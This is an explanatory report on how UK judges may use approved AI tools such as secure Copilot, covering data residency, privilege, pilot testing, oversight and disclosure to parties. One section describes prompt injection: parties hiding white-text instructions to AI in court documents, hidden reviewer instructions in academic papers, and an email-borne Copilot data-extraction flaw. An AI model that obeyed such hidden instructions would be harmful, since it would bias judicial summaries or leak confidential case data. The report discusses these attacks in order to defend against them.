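The position statement allows judges to use only approved AI tools for judicial purposes. This is meant to prevent the serious harm a judge could do by pasting case papers into the wrong program, even if they check the resulting summary perfectly. According to Rose, the tools' features must include UK data residency, enterprise data protection and disabled web access. Rose is paraphrasing, but "include" suggests that these three conditions are a minimum and that the steering group, which approves tools, can ask for more. All three concern what happens to information, so a tool could meet them and still write bad summaries.

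### The version of Copilot that judges have

Neither Rose nor Scottish Legal News names an approved tool, but the judiciary's secure version of Microsoft Copilot is presumably one. A routine software update put Copilot Chat on all judicial devices, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary announced in April 2025. Artificial Lawyer's *UK Courts Roll Out Microsoft Copilot For Judges, Update GenAI Rules* (2025) reports that guidance issued that month promised judges "enterprise data protection" under the privacy and security rules that cover Microsoft 365.

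Enterprise data protection is Microsoft's name for a set of promises to organisations that buy its software, so the second condition may have started as a description of Copilot. Another supplier might offer equally good protection under a different name, so the steering group would do better to compare what suppliers promise than to look for that term.

The judiciary's assurance that data stays private applies only while judges are logged in to their eJudiciary accounts. Many AI companies sell public and business versions of the same tool, and Goodwin (2026) warns that the data terms of the two versions may differ significantly. A judge who opens Copilot at home with a personal account will see a similar tool but won't necessarily get the same protection. Under the October 2025 guidance, judges should use work devices for AI, which makes this mistake less likely.

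Some judges have a more powerful version of Copilot. The Judicial Office bought 300 Copilot 365 licences for leadership judges in July 2025, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament. These judges range from the Lady Chief Justice to those who run individual Crown Court centres.

| Tool | Who can use it | What it can draw on | Suitable for confidential papers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Chat through eJudiciary | All judges | Its training and what the judge gives it | Yes |
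| Copilot 365 | Leadership judges | The same, plus the judge's emails and files | Yes |
| Public chatbot | Anyone | Its training, what the user gives it and often the web | No |

The table leaves out the in-house system that Birss mentioned, because he gave few details of it.

### UK data residency

Data residency is a promise about where a company stores its customers' data. When a judge asks Copilot to summarise a witness statement, a model in a data centre processes the text, and the system usually stores a record of the exchange. In its narrowest sense, residency covers only where the data is stored, not where the model processes it.

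The difference between storing data in the UK and processing it there has mattered for Copilot. Microsoft used to warn in its documentation that Copilot might send requests to data centres in other regions at busy times. In November 2025 the company announced that UK customers would be able to have their requests processed in the UK under normal conditions by the end of that year. It is unclear whether the judiciary's condition requires UK processing or only UK storage, and requiring both would be safer.

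The condition mainly reduces the risk that a foreign government or court will get hold of case papers. It is stricter than UK data protection law, which lets organisations send personal data abroad with suitable safeguards. But some risk remains when the supplier is American. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can use a warrant or other legal order to make a company hand over data it controls, even if the data is in another country. A Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French data would never reach the American authorities without France's agreement, though he said this had never happened.

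This hardly matters in a dispute about kitchen worktops, but it might if the US government is seeking to extradite someone whose medical records are in the court bundle.

A UK data centre doesn't guarantee that the tool will keep working either. The technology lawyers Tumbridge and Peake distinguish data residency from broader sovereignty, which includes control over the AI models. They report that Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If a court's software depended on a model covered by such an order, the court could lose the use of that software even if all its data were in London.

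### Enterprise data protection

The second condition depends partly on contracts. Microsoft promises business customers that it will process their data on their behalf and will not use their prompts or Copilot's answers to train its foundation models, the general-purpose models that products like Copilot run on. It also promises security measures such as encryption and keeping each customer's data separate.

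The promise about training matters because language models sometimes memorise parts of their training data. Researchers have extracted real people's names and contact details from a model with the right prompts. A model is unlikely to reproduce a passage that appears only once in its training data, but if it did memorise a child's medical history, reliably removing the history would be very difficult.

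A judge can't check whether Microsoft keeps these promises and has to rely on the contract, the company's interest in its reputation, and whatever checks the judiciary and the ministry made. According to an answer on Parallel Parliament, the data protection impact assessment for Copilot was meant to ensure that judges' use of it complied with data protection law. Such an assessment should identify risks before an organisation starts using a system, but it can't rule out later problems.

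The condition also gives less protection against people inside the system. Business versions of Copilot normally keep records that the customer's administrators can search. If a judge asks for the weakest points in the Home Office's case, someone who reads the question may be able to tell which way the judge is leaning. Neither the Home Office nor officials elsewhere in government should see it before judgment. The reported conditions don't specify who may read judges' prompts, so a tool could keep them from every outside company and still let civil servants read prompts they shouldn't see. The judiciary should decide who has access, especially for a system that the Ministry of Justice helped to build.

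Leadership judges face another internal risk. Copilot 365 is designed to show users only what they already have permission to open, but people often have access to more than they realise. If someone saved a complaint about a colleague in a shared folder years ago, an ordinary search for that colleague's name might now find and summarise it.

### Disabled web access

Many chatbots can search the web while answering a question. The software sends a query to a search engine and adds text from the results to the user's prompt, and the model then answers using both. If web access is disabled, the model can use only its training and whatever the judge or the judge's systems supply.

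Turning off web access protects the parties' right to know and answer the material in their case. Suppose the judge in the case of the cyclist and the driver asks for a summary of the evidence, and the tool finds a local news story about faulty traffic lights at the same junction. The story might be wrong or about a different month, but neither side would have had a chance to point this out. The judge might not notice that one sentence of the summary came from outside the bundle. Turning off web access also keeps the tool from putting a witness's name into a search query, which would send the name outside the protected system.

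However, the model can still bring in outside material from its training. Years of newspaper articles about a well-known businessman, for example, could affect how it describes him in a summary. This influence is harder to detect than a web search because there is no link to the articles.

The model's training data may also be out of date. A model trained on data up to the summer of 2026 could give a judge a confident answer that the High Court still has a Chancery Division, although the Business and Property Division replaced it on 1 October. With web access, the model could retrieve the current information.

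For the same reason, the tool can't check a citation online. If a litigant cites an unfamiliar case and the judge asks an offline Copilot whether it exists, the answer is a guess based on training, so the tool may wrongly confirm a convincing fake or dismiss a real decision from last month. The judge has to look for the case in a law report or on the National Archives' free website.

Connecting the tool only to a reliable database of judgments might work better. The tool could then confirm that a case exists without bringing in news stories about the parties. It is unclear whether the judiciary would count this as web access.

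The restriction may also make approved tools less attractive. The part-time judge who told Rozenberg that the secure Copilot was poor at finding sources of law thought this was probably because it could access only limited information. The Nuffield Foundation said in July 2026, before the position statement, that judges, like lawyers and litigants in person, increasingly use general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT and Claude informally. That doesn't mean they are pasting in confidential papers. But some judges will be tempted to use the tools on their phones if the approved one is much worse.

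### A family report in a public chatbot

Suppose a family judge pastes a social worker's 40-page report about a six-year-old girl into the free version of ChatGPT and asks for a chronology. OpenAI now has the girl's name, her school and her mother's psychiatric history under its consumer terms, and may use the text for training unless the judge has turned that off. The family court has lost control of the report, even though a stranger won't find it through a Google search.

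The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary tells judges to treat anything they enter into a public chatbot as "published to all the world". The judge in this example would have to contact their leadership judge and the Judicial Office and, because the report contains personal data, also report a data incident. The law firm Bates Wells explains that a personal data breach under the UK GDPR includes unauthorised disclosure as well as loss or theft. Family cases about children are usually private, and publishing information from them can be contempt of court, though it is doubtful whether typing it into a chatbot would count as publishing.

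Judges can use the secure version of Copilot to work with sensitive material. In *Re B*, Her Honour Judge Hesford had to establish how an eight-month-old girl had suffered a fractured skull. Both parents had learning difficulties, so after writing the full judgment she used Copilot to produce a simplified version and another in bullet points. The Law Gazette reported that the lawyers on all sides agreed to this and found the results "immensely useful". If the judge had used a public chatbot, she would have had to remove everything confidential first, which might have left little of the judgment to simplify.

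### Confidentiality and legal privilege

Legal professional privilege lets people keep communications with their lawyers secret, even from a court. It belongs to the client and applies only to confidential communications.

The Upper Tribunal dealt with AI and privilege in a November 2025 decision, *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department*. Lawyers in two cases had used AI for research and drafting, and fake citations had reached the tribunal. Most of the decision is about those citations, but the judges added that uploading confidential documents to a tool such as ChatGPT places them "on the internet in the public domain", which breaches confidentiality and waives privilege. They said a lawyer who did this should be referred to the Information Commissioner. The Commissioner does not supervise courts when they act judicially, so the duty to tell the Judicial Office matters more when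 a judge makes the same mistake.

The tribunal confusingly called ChatGPT an "open-source" tool. Anyone can inspect and reuse the code of open-source software, but OpenAI does not release the code or main models behind ChatGPT. A court could run an open model on its own computers without sending anything to an outside company, which might be the most private option. The Law Gazette more helpfully distinguishes freely accessible tools from closed systems such as private versions of Copilot.

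The tribunal's claim about the public domain is also too strong as a description of the technology, since a private chat doesn't normally appear on a public web page. Birss gave a better reason for the rule in his April 2026 speech, published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary. He said there might be more to say about what happens to the information, but that nobody could assume it stayed confidential.

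The tribunal thought closed tools could summarise documents without these risks. Osborne Clarke (2026) is slightly more cautious, saying that closed tools pose fewer risks but that there is too little case law to be sure. Birss thought it hard to see how a lawyer's use of a secure system could affect the client's privilege, since lawyers may consult textbooks without the client losing it.

Judges rarely see privileged documents, because parties are entitled to withhold them. But a judge may have to read one to decide whether the claim to privilege is justified. If the judge pasted it into a public chatbot, treating the client as having waived privilege would be unfair, because the client had done nothing. The law would probably still protect the document, but it couldn't undo the disclosure to the chatbot company.

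Litigants in person have a different problem, which is that their conversations with a chatbot may not be privileged. As a test, Birss told ChatGPT that his builder had broken a window while fixing his kitchen, and asked whether he could sue. It explained negligence and contract law, then offered a more precise view if he gave it more details. He compared this to a new client's first exchange with a lawyer, which would be privileged. But in 2013 the Supreme Court refused to extend this kind of privilege to advice from accountants, and using a public chatbot also raises a problem of confidentiality. A homeowner who admits to ChatGPT that he dropped a pan on the worktop might therefore have to show that conversation to the builder.

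### Hidden instructions in parties' documents

The AI guidance warns judges about white text, which a party can use to hide instructions to an AI system in a document. This can work because a language model receives both the judge's request and the party's document as text, and cannot always tell which parts are instructions. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found hidden messages in 17 academic papers, many of them instructions for AI reviewers to give only positive comments.

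The first two conditions offer almost no protection against instructions hidden in a document. A hidden instruction works just as well in a UK data centre, and enterprise data protection mainly covers where information goes after the judge enters it. Here the judge has deliberately put the document into the approved tool and is allowed to do so.

Disabling web access helps a little, because the tool can't pick up hidden instructions from web pages. It also closes one route by which an instruction might make the tool send information out, though there can be others. In June 2025 security researchers disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that would have let an attacker extract confidential data by sending the user an email, even if the user clicked on nothing. Microsoft fixed the flaw. Leadership judges are more exposed to this kind of attack than a judge who only uploads a bundle, because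 Copilot 365 can search their emails, some of which come from strangers.

Judges have some protection because they must read the original document anyway, but software could help by displaying any hidden text before summarising the document. A court couldn't reject every file with hidden text, because scanning software often adds an invisible layer of text to make a page searchable. Someone would have to read the hidden text, and a sentence telling the reader to favour the builder would be fairly hard to explain as a by-product of scanning.

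## How court AI is tested and who approves it

The three technical conditions protect information, but they don't show whether a tool works. The judiciary uses pilots to test that, and a central steering group must assess each tool before judges can use it. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary promises "robust testing" in its position statement. It has described what its pilots covered but does not appear to have published any results, so outsiders can't yet judge whether the testing has been robust.

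### What the pilots covered

The pilots took place in controlled settings and started with lower-risk uses, Scottish Legal News reported. They involved seven kinds of work, including transcription, redaction and administrative tasks. They covered reliability, checking, sensitive material and, in the words of the statement Rose quotes, "the safeguards necessary for operational use".

"Lower-risk" presumably means lower than deciding cases, because some of these tasks can do serious harm. A redaction tool that misses a child's surname may publicly identify the child. A summary can omit important evidence, which a judge who trusts it too much would then miss. Searching a leadership judge's emails is much safer than either of these tasks.

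The pilots addressed sensible questions, and the answers would be easy to publish. For instance, the judiciary could report that a tool missed 12 names in 200 judgments, that judges caught ten of them, and that checking took 15 minutes per judgment. A lawyer in a family case could use figures like these to tell whether to worry.

### Published results from courts and tribunals

The most specific public result comes from the Immigration and Asylum Chamber, which hears appeals against Home Office decisions. Judges there have piloted Justice Transcribe, a tool the Ministry of Justice developed in-house. It transcribes hearings as they happen and turns the transcript into structured case notes and other documents. The Justice AI Unit's *Justice Transcribe in Courts* lists three "pilot signals": less manual note-taking, faster preparation of documents, and more time for judges to engage with the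 parties and the evidence. It gives no numbers for these signals and no error rate.

The ministry's 2025 action plan called the early findings from this chamber "encouraging", according to the Law Gazette. That may be fair, but it doesn't show how often the tool gets an asylum seeker's words wrong.

A more useful test may be coming. In April 2026 the ministry announced that HMCTS would measure how accurately Justice Transcribe records Crown Court proceedings. The aim is to give victims free transcripts; commercial ones can cost hundreds or even thousands of pounds.

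The best-known figure for Justice Transcribe concerns probation officers, who supervise offenders in the community. The National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement*, a case study of 14 October 2026, covers their use of the tool, which could save them an estimated 450,000 hours a year, Scottish Legal News reported. The estimate is weak evidence of the tool's value in courts, because a probation officer can correct the notes soon after meeting someone they know, whereas an appeal judge may read a transcript months after a hearing they did not attend.

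Independent research fills few of these gaps. Sargeant's *Artificial intelligence & justice* (2026) counted seven HMCTS tools, of which two were live, three were in pilots and two were exploratory. Only one had a published evaluation, a 2020 report on software that helps lawyers find relevant documents in large commercial cases. In that report, 85% of the lawyers who responded said the software did not save costs, and about 42% said it made disclosure less accurate. They had chosen to take part, so their views may not be typical, and the software predates modern generative AI.

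Sargeant found no published evaluation of Copilot in HMCTS or the ministry, though she points out that this doesn't rule out internal ones. The judiciary may well have tested its tools thoroughly, but the public currently can't verify that.

### Errors in transcripts

Researchers usually measure transcription errors by the word error rate, (*S* + *D* + *I*)/*N*, where *S* is the number of words the software replaced with a different word, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number of words spoken.

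Ireland's Courts Service tested a €170,000 transcription system on recordings from courthouses across the country. TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026) reports 585 errors in more than 30,000 words checked by hand. The service gave the error rate as 2.2%, although 585 errors in 30,000 words is slightly under 2%. Poor audio caused more trouble than regional accents.

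This is a good result from a fairly small test of 30,000 words, or a little over three hours of ordinary speech. Even at a 2.2% error rate, a five-hour hearing of about 45,000 words would contain roughly 1,000 errors. The Irish service doesn't plan to replace its official transcripts with the system. Judges and staff will use it to find a passage and then listen to the recording, which avoids much of the danger because they hear what the witness said.

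Harder recordings produce more errors. *Automatic transcription in policing contexts* reports an error rate of 10.3%, which would mean more than 4,600 errors in the same five-hour hearing. About 60% of the errors were wrong words, and the rest were words the software left out or added.

The researchers also graded the wrong words by whether they made sense in context and whether they changed the meaning considerably. This is a big improvement on the word error rate, which counts a missing "um" and a missing "not" as equally bad. Sargeant describes a test on UK Supreme Court hearings in which a general-purpose system transcribed "my lady" as "melody". Any lawyer would spot that mistake, but a reader would have no reason to check a transcript that turned fifteen pounds into fifty.

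Training a system on relevant material can reduce its errors. The researchers in the Supreme Court test trained their own system on 139 hours of edited transcripts and legal texts, and its error rate was eight or nine percentage points lower than that of two general-purpose systems. But the Supreme Court mostly hears barristers arguing about law, so a system that does well there may struggle to transcribe a frightened teenager or an interpreter talking over a witness.

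### Social workers' notes in family cases

Some AI transcripts reach judges as part of the evidence. Before a family court decides where a child should live, a social worker may interview the parents and write an assessment. Many social workers now use AI to record and write up these meetings. In September, *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reported findings that this practice was "impacting the integrity of written documents" and created "significant risks" for family justice.

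Local authorities, not judges, choose the tools that social workers use, so the findings don't show that the judiciary's pilots went badly. The judges' steering group has no obvious power over these tools, but their errors can still end up in a judgment.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, interviewed 39 social workers and senior staff at 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. Sargeant reports that almost all the social workers found the AI tools useful, mainly because the tools reduced the time they spent on paperwork. They also described serious mistakes, including a case in which the AI had invented references to suicidal thoughts. Tools mistranscribed people with accents or dialects, put irrelevant material into children's files, and made notes sound more clinical than the conversation had been.

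If an AI tool wrongly records that a mother had suicidal thoughts, the error could change a court's view of whether she can care for her baby. The social worker might notice it the same afternoon but would be much less likely to notice it when giving evidence a year later. The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) discusses research on these tools by JUSTICE, a law reform charity. One problem is that nobody keeps the original audio, so the mother has no recording to support her if she denies having said it.

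A judge could follow every rule in the position statement and still rely on this mistake, because the judge would be reading a professional's signed report, with no AI output to verify. Keeping the audio until the case ends would help more than a better transcription tool, but it would mean storing many very private conversations.

### Errors in summaries and other written work

The Home Office has tested AI summaries of asylum interviews. According to Sargeant, staff using them took on average 23 minutes (32%) less to review interview transcripts. But technical specialists had first checked every summary and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or left information out. Even after that, 23% of users were not fully confident in the information in the summaries.

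In a sample of the resulting decisions, quality was about the same with and without the tool. However, the sample only included summaries that had passed the specialists' check, which removed the worst 9%. When a judge asks Copilot for a summary, no specialist checks it first.

Checking can also use up all the time that AI saves. When Hertfordshire police tried AI-written witness statements, the drafts contained hallucinations, presented events in a confusing order and were too formal. Correcting them took so much work that officers saved no time.

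For ordinary office work, the closest evidence is a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot at the Department for Business and Trade in late 2024. Staff reported saving an average of 1.3 hours on each written document, but scheduling took them longer with Copilot. People in legal and policy roles found it less suitable for their main work. 22% of respondents had noticed at least one hallucination and 43% had noticed none, though the second figure offers little reassurance because convincing hallucinations can go unnoticed.

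The table sets the closest published evidence beside each task that the judiciary piloted.

| Task | Closest published evidence | From an English court or tribunal? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Error rates of 2.2% in Irish courts and 10.3% in policing | No |
| Summarisation | Specialists removed 9% of the Home Office's asylum summaries | No |
| Redaction | Birss's account of using AI to anonymise judgments | Yes, but no error rate |
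| Accessible language | Lawyers' praise for two simplified judgments in *Re B* | Yes, but only one case |
| Chronologies | None known | No |
| Document analysis | Lawyers' views of older disclosure software | Yes, but not a judge's tool |
| Administrative and leadership tasks | Time savings that civil servants reported | No |

Most of these tests used models from 2024 or 2025, and newer models would probably do better. That makes new results more valuable, because a judge who reads that 9% of summaries failed can't tell whether the failure rate for today's Copilot is 5% or 0.5%.

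### How the steering group approves a tool

If HMCTS wanted to give family judges a tool that builds chronologies from medical and social work records, the proposal would go to the central steering group, which Birss chairs. According to Scottish Legal News, the group assesses legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues before a new product or use can proceed. Scottish Legal News names only these five areas, so the questions in the table are examples.

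| Area | A question the group might ask about the chronology tool |
|---|---|
| Legal | Could its choice of events displace the judge's assessment of the evidence? |
| Ethical | Does it work as well for parents who speak through an interpreter? |
| Operational | How long does a judge need to check a chronology of 60 events? |
| Security | Could hidden text in a document change what the tool includes? |
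| Data protection | Who can open the child's records, and when does the system delete them? |

If the answers are poor, the group can stop the tool or send it back. Otherwise, the group goes on to oversee its development, testing and deployment. It would be sensible to approve a small pilot and look at the results before giving the tool to every family judge.

The group's power over new uses matters as much as its power over new products, because a judge who has Copilot for tidying up emails can also ask it to assess a witness's credibility. The group can forbid this but can't easily prevent it, since using a general-purpose chatbot for a different task only requires typing a different request. A tool that only makes chronologies is easier to control.

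Test results may also soon be out of date because general-purpose models change often, as Sargeant warns in a policy brief that accompanies her review. If Microsoft replaces the model behind Copilot in March, the judiciary's January tests will have been run on a different system with the same name. The group should treat a new model as a new product, or at least repeat the most important tests.

The group also provides a way to escalate concerns. Suppose a judge in Leeds notices that the chronology tool keeps leaving out hospital visits recorded in handwriting. Correcting her own chronology would not help other judges who use the tool, but if she reports the fault, the group can warn them, suspend the tool and ask the supplier to fix it. Somebody should also do the harder and more embarrassing work of looking for finished cases in which the fault may have mattered.

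An escalation route works only if the people at the top act on what they are told. The Post Office scandal is a good reason to take this seriously. Courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters largely because accounting software showed money missing, while people who knew the software had faults failed to tell the courts.

### Training

It is unclear whether judges must take any of the Judicial College's training before they use an approved tool. They probably should, because training affects whether a tool will work as well for other judges as it did in a pilot. Judges who volunteer for a pilot are likely to be keen on technology and to get a lot of help. If every judge is then given the tool with only a link to a recorded talk, it may work less well.

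Sargeant describes an American trial that gives some idea of the difference support makes. In the trial, 91 legal aid workers used paid AI tools, and some also got tailored training, regular times to ask questions, and weekly emails with ideas for using the tools. The group with this extra support did better on eight of nine measures, significantly so on five. Over 70% of participants were at least as concerned about AI after the trial as before it, which would be a fairly healthy result for judges.

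### The government's programme and judicial independence

The Ministry of Justice has its own plans for court AI and much more money than the judiciary. Its *AI action plan for justice* (2025) created the Justice AI Unit and adopted an approach called "Scan, Pilot, Scale", which means looking for promising uses, trying them, and expanding those that work. The plan also has a steering group, and HMCTS set up a separate one in June 2025.

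| Group | Run by | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Central steering group | The judiciary | Assess and oversee AI tools for judges |
| HMCTS AI steering group | The courts service | Help to introduce AI across courts and tribunals |
| Cross-departmental AI steering group | The Ministry of Justice | Oversee the ministry's action plan |

Computer Weekly reported that in February 2026 ministers announced more than £50 million to continue digitising the county courts and a further £20 million for a digital system in the High Court. Most of this money is for replacing paper and old software, not for testing AI, but AI tools need digital files to work on.

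In June, David Lammy, the deputy prime minister and Lord Chancellor, announced the AI assistants for Crown Court judges to tackle record backlogs, according to Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* (2026). Civil Service World's *Lammy* (2026) reported his claim that AI would save "thousands of days" of the ministry's staff time. The government's press release, *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*, says the aim is to improve productivity and efficiency and shorten waits for victims. In it, the government promises to trial the technology in "highly controlled environments" before anyone uses it in the Crown Court, and says it must meet the standard judges and lawyers require.

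These are reasonable aims, and a victim who has waited three years for a trial would share them. But a judge also has to be fair to the defendant, even when that takes longer. The planned tool for finding trial-ready cases is also meant to group similar hearings, and someone has to decide what it should favour. If its designers want as many trials as possible each week, it may put short, simple cases first and leave a complicated fraud case waiting. The ministry's priorities would then affect who got a trial, even if no minister interfered in any particular case.

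The problem is more serious when the government is a party. In the Immigration and Asylum Chamber, the Home Office is on one side of nearly every appeal, and another government department supplies the tool that turns the hearing into case notes. There is no evidence that anyone has designed it to favour the Home Office, but an asylum seeker who loses could fairly question whether the government should be the one testing it.

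The judges' steering group can refuse a tool, which is a protection, but refusing would be awkward once the ministry had spent a year building the tool and a minister had publicly announced it. The group would also need an alternative, and ministers control most of the money for one.

The chair, Birss, is also in a slightly awkward position because he has worked with HMCTS and the ministry on in-house transcription, which he called "very exciting", the New Law Journal reported. Someone who helped to develop a tool shouldn't be the main person deciding whether it works. Birss is still an obvious choice to chair the group, since he knows more about judicial AI than almost any other judge, but he could leave that decision to other members or ask outside researchers to run the tests.

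HMCTS has also become a little more open to using AI in work close to judicial decisions. In December 2025 it told lawyers' representatives that its plans covered "judicial task assistance" but explicitly avoided judicial decision-making (HMCTS, *Strategic Engagement Group Meeting Chair's Summary*, 2025). Six months later, O'Reilly (2026) wrote in *Using artificial intelligence to improve justice services*, a post on HMCTS's official blog, that AI might in future assist with "certain aspects of judicial decision-making", though it would not replace judges in final determinations.

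These positions don't quite contradict each other, but the second allows more. O'Reilly also says that HMCTS tests, reviews and monitors every AI tool before and after introducing it, and that people should be able to challenge an AI system's outputs. Publishing the test results would make those outputs much easier to challenge.

### What efficiency figures leave out

Sargeant found 45 AI tools in or close to the UK justice system, of which 27 were live. Only seven of the 45 had a published evaluation, and 22 of the live tools had none. Three of the seven evaluations were the government's assessments of its own tools, and a vendor paid for another.

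Her main criticism is that evaluations measure speed and staff satisfaction instead of what happens to the people whose cases go through the system. An evaluation may show that a judge wrote up a hearing in half the time, but not whether the losing party understood the decision or felt that the judge had listened.

Supporters of the ministry's programme could argue that a faster decision is itself a benefit, and Sargeant agrees, but saving a judge's time doesn't always speed up a case. If a Crown Court trial is waiting for a barrister or a free courtroom, a quicker summary won't bring it forward. Similarly, staff at the Department for Business and Trade reported saving time with Copilot, but the evaluation found no evidence that the department had become more productive.

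The review also found no UK evaluation that tested whether human checks work, although the judiciary treats them as its main safeguard. Developers said that a human checks the output of 17 of the 45 tools and that no human checks the output of ten. It was unclear whether a human checks the output of the other 18.

Tools can also add to one another's mistakes. A Home Office tool might summarise an asylum seeker's interview before an official refuses the claim. On appeal, Justice Transcribe might record the hearing, and the judge might ask Copilot to summarise the papers. Each tool could pass its own test, but if the first summary left out a detail about torture, the later tools might never recover it. Sargeant says this cumulative effect is largely unstudied.

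Court AI will become harder to study as the software does more by itself. In October 2026 the Law Society, the professional body for solicitors in England and Wales, warned about agentic AI, systems that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. A chatbot summarises the document a judge gives it, whereas an agent might choose which documents to open, search for relevant law, compile a list of issues and draft directions to the parties. It isn't clear whether the judge's duty to approve every AI output covers only the final draft or all the choices that led to it. Testing only the final draft wouldn't show whether the agent had failed to open a relevant file.

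### How to test one tool properly

Justice Transcribe's use in asylum appeals would be a good place to start testing, because the stakes are high and a pilot has already taken place. Researchers outside the ministry and the judiciary could run the tool on recordings of finished appeals, so that a mistake would not harm anyone, and compare each result with a careful human transcript.

| Question | What to measure |
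|---|---|
| Are the transcripts accurate? | Word errors, with a separate count of those that change the meaning |
| Do they work equally well for everyone? | The same errors by accent, language, interpreter and sound quality |
| Do the case notes leave anything out? | How many points they miss from a list that experienced judges made beforehand |
| Do judges catch the mistakes? | The share of deliberately planted errors that they correct |
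| Does the tool save time? | Total time for each case, including checking |
| Does it help the people in the case? | Waiting time, successful appeals, and whether they understood the decision |

The last question needs live cases, so it would have to wait until the tool had passed the others. To test the others, half the judges should use the tool and half should take their own notes. Judges' notes also contain mistakes and leave a lot out, and it would be unfair to reject the tool for errors that people make just as often.

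The test has to include enough transcripts to find rare errors. If researchers check *n* transcripts and find no serious error, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below 3/*n*. For 300 transcripts, that limit is about 1%. But if only 30 of those hearings involved a Kurdish interpreter, the rate for such hearings could still be as high as about 10%.

Small groups need extra attention because an average can hide poor results for them. Sargeant describes an Australian system that sends requests for free legal help to the right team of lawyers. On a common measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, it scored 0.67 overall but only 0.54 for older people.

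The researchers should also publish the pass mark before they start. Otherwise, they might later accept an error rate that they would originally have counted as a failure.

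## What parties and the public are told about judges' use of AI

Published test results would help people decide whether to trust a tool in general, but the homeowner in the kitchen dispute wouldn't learn from them whether the judge had used it in his case.

Open justice is the principle that courts work in public. Anyone can normally attend a hearing, reporters can describe it, and judges give reasons for their decisions. In *Scott v Scott* (1913), the lower courts held a wife in contempt for sending the transcript of her private annulment hearing to three people, including her husband's father. The House of Lords disagreed and insisted that courts must generally sit in public. In *Cape v Dring* (2019), the Supreme Court gave two main purposes for the principle: to let the public scrutinise judges, and to help people understand how the system works and why judges decide as they do.

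Judges deliberate in private, and the parties have no general right to see a judge's notes or first draft, or to know what the judge discussed with colleagues. The principle of open justice therefore doesn't settle whether a judge must disclose using AI, because that use might count either as private deliberation or as part of how the court handled the evidence.

### What the judiciary has promised

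The judiciary has done much more to publish its rules on AI than to have judges tell the parties what AI did in their case.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary says it puts its AI guidance online "to promote transparency, open justice and public confidence". The position statement makes a similar commitment. Rose quotes it as listing transparency, alongside pilots, training and governance, among the things that will "maintain public confidence and uphold open justice". Publication has already been useful, because the argument on the UK Human Rights Blog about whether chatbots remember everything depended on outsiders being able to read what judges had been told.

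Ministers also rely on the published guidance. According to Parallel Parliament, when a member of the House of Lords asked in December 2025 what safeguards ensured transparency, Baroness Levitt replied that the guidance was on the judiciary's website. That answers a question about policy, but it would not help a litigant who wanted to know whether a judge had used AI in a particular judgment.

Under the October 2025 guidance, judges are "not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work" behind a judgment in an individual case. "Generally" allows for exceptions, but the guidance gives no examples. Neither Rose nor Scottish Legal News reports that the position statement requires judges to tell the parties when they use AI. The statement's commitment to transparency could support such a duty, but because the statement guides senior judges and officials, "transparency" may refer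 mostly to what the judiciary tells the public.

If the homeowner's defence looks as if a chatbot wrote it, the judge may ask him whether one did and what he checked. He could ask the judge the same question, but the guidance doesn't require the judge to answer.

The ordinary law of fairness fills a small part of this gap. A judge who finds an important new fact or authority after the hearing must normally let the parties comment before relying on it. If Copilot's output reminded the judge of a case about cracked stone that neither side had mentioned, the judge would have to raise the case with the parties, but would not necessarily have to mention Copilot.

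### Byrom's questions about Copilot

Natalie Byrom, who researches access to justice, found that even the general information was limited. Her November 2026 report for the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory, a research body, examines privately owned technology in the family courts and makes 26 recommendations to improve governance, transparency and consumer protection. According to *Delegated By Default?*, a short notice about the report from ExChange Wales, she argues that courts and government increasingly rely on private companies by default, without adequate regulation, oversight or safeguards.

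Judges seem to have got Copilot Chat "by default", as it arrived on their devices in a routine software update. The judiciary already used Microsoft's products, so Microsoft's chatbot was the easiest to adopt. That may well have been the right choice, but the public had little chance to hear the reasons for it. Openness matters more in the family courts because they usually hear cases about children in private, so fewer outsiders are present to notice when something goes wrong.

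Byrom identified four things the public could not find out about judges' Copilot. The position statement, published a month before her report, partly addresses all four.

| Byrom's question | What the position statement adds | What the public still needs |
|---|---|---|
| How did anyone decide it was safe? | Three technical conditions and five areas of assessment | The assessment of Copilot itself |
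| What should judges use it for? | Seven piloted tasks and four limits | A list of approved uses for each tool |
| Who monitors it? | A steering group under the lead judge for AI | Regular reports of what the group finds |
| How can a litigant object? | A route for escalating concerns | Confirmation that litigants can use it |

The statement is strongest on monitoring, because a named judge is now in charge of it. The October 2025 guidance covered monitoring only in part. It tells judges whose staff use AI on an HMCTS or Ministry of Justice laptop to make sure that an HMCTS service manager has approved it. This is slightly odd, because it gives an agency of the executive a say in how a judge's assistant works.

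The public knows which safety questions the steering group asks but not the answers, and the judiciary has not published its pilot results. The simplest remedy would be to publish the data protection impact assessment for Copilot, without any details that would help a hacker. Litigants can't easily compel disclosure, because the Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers the ministry but not judges.

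The right to object is the weakest point. Suppose a mother in a family case doesn't want the judge to summarise her psychiatric records with Copilot. The steering group's route for raising concerns may be only for judges and staff. She could ask the judge, who could refuse, and she could appeal later only if something was wrong with the decision or the procedure. A veto would go too far, since parties can't stop a judge from using a judicial assistant. But her objection might still be useful if, for example, she points out that half the records are handwritten and that software often misreads handwriting. To do that in time, she has to know about the summary before the judge relies on it.

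### The arguments over telling the parties

Parties know their own case better than anyone else in the courtroom, so they are well placed to spot mistakes if they know where to look. They also need to know in time to have them corrected. Judge McNall's postscript in the 2025 tax case was frank, but it came at the end of the decision, when neither side could correct his summaries except by appealing. In *Re B*, by contrast, the lawyers agreed to the simplified judgments.

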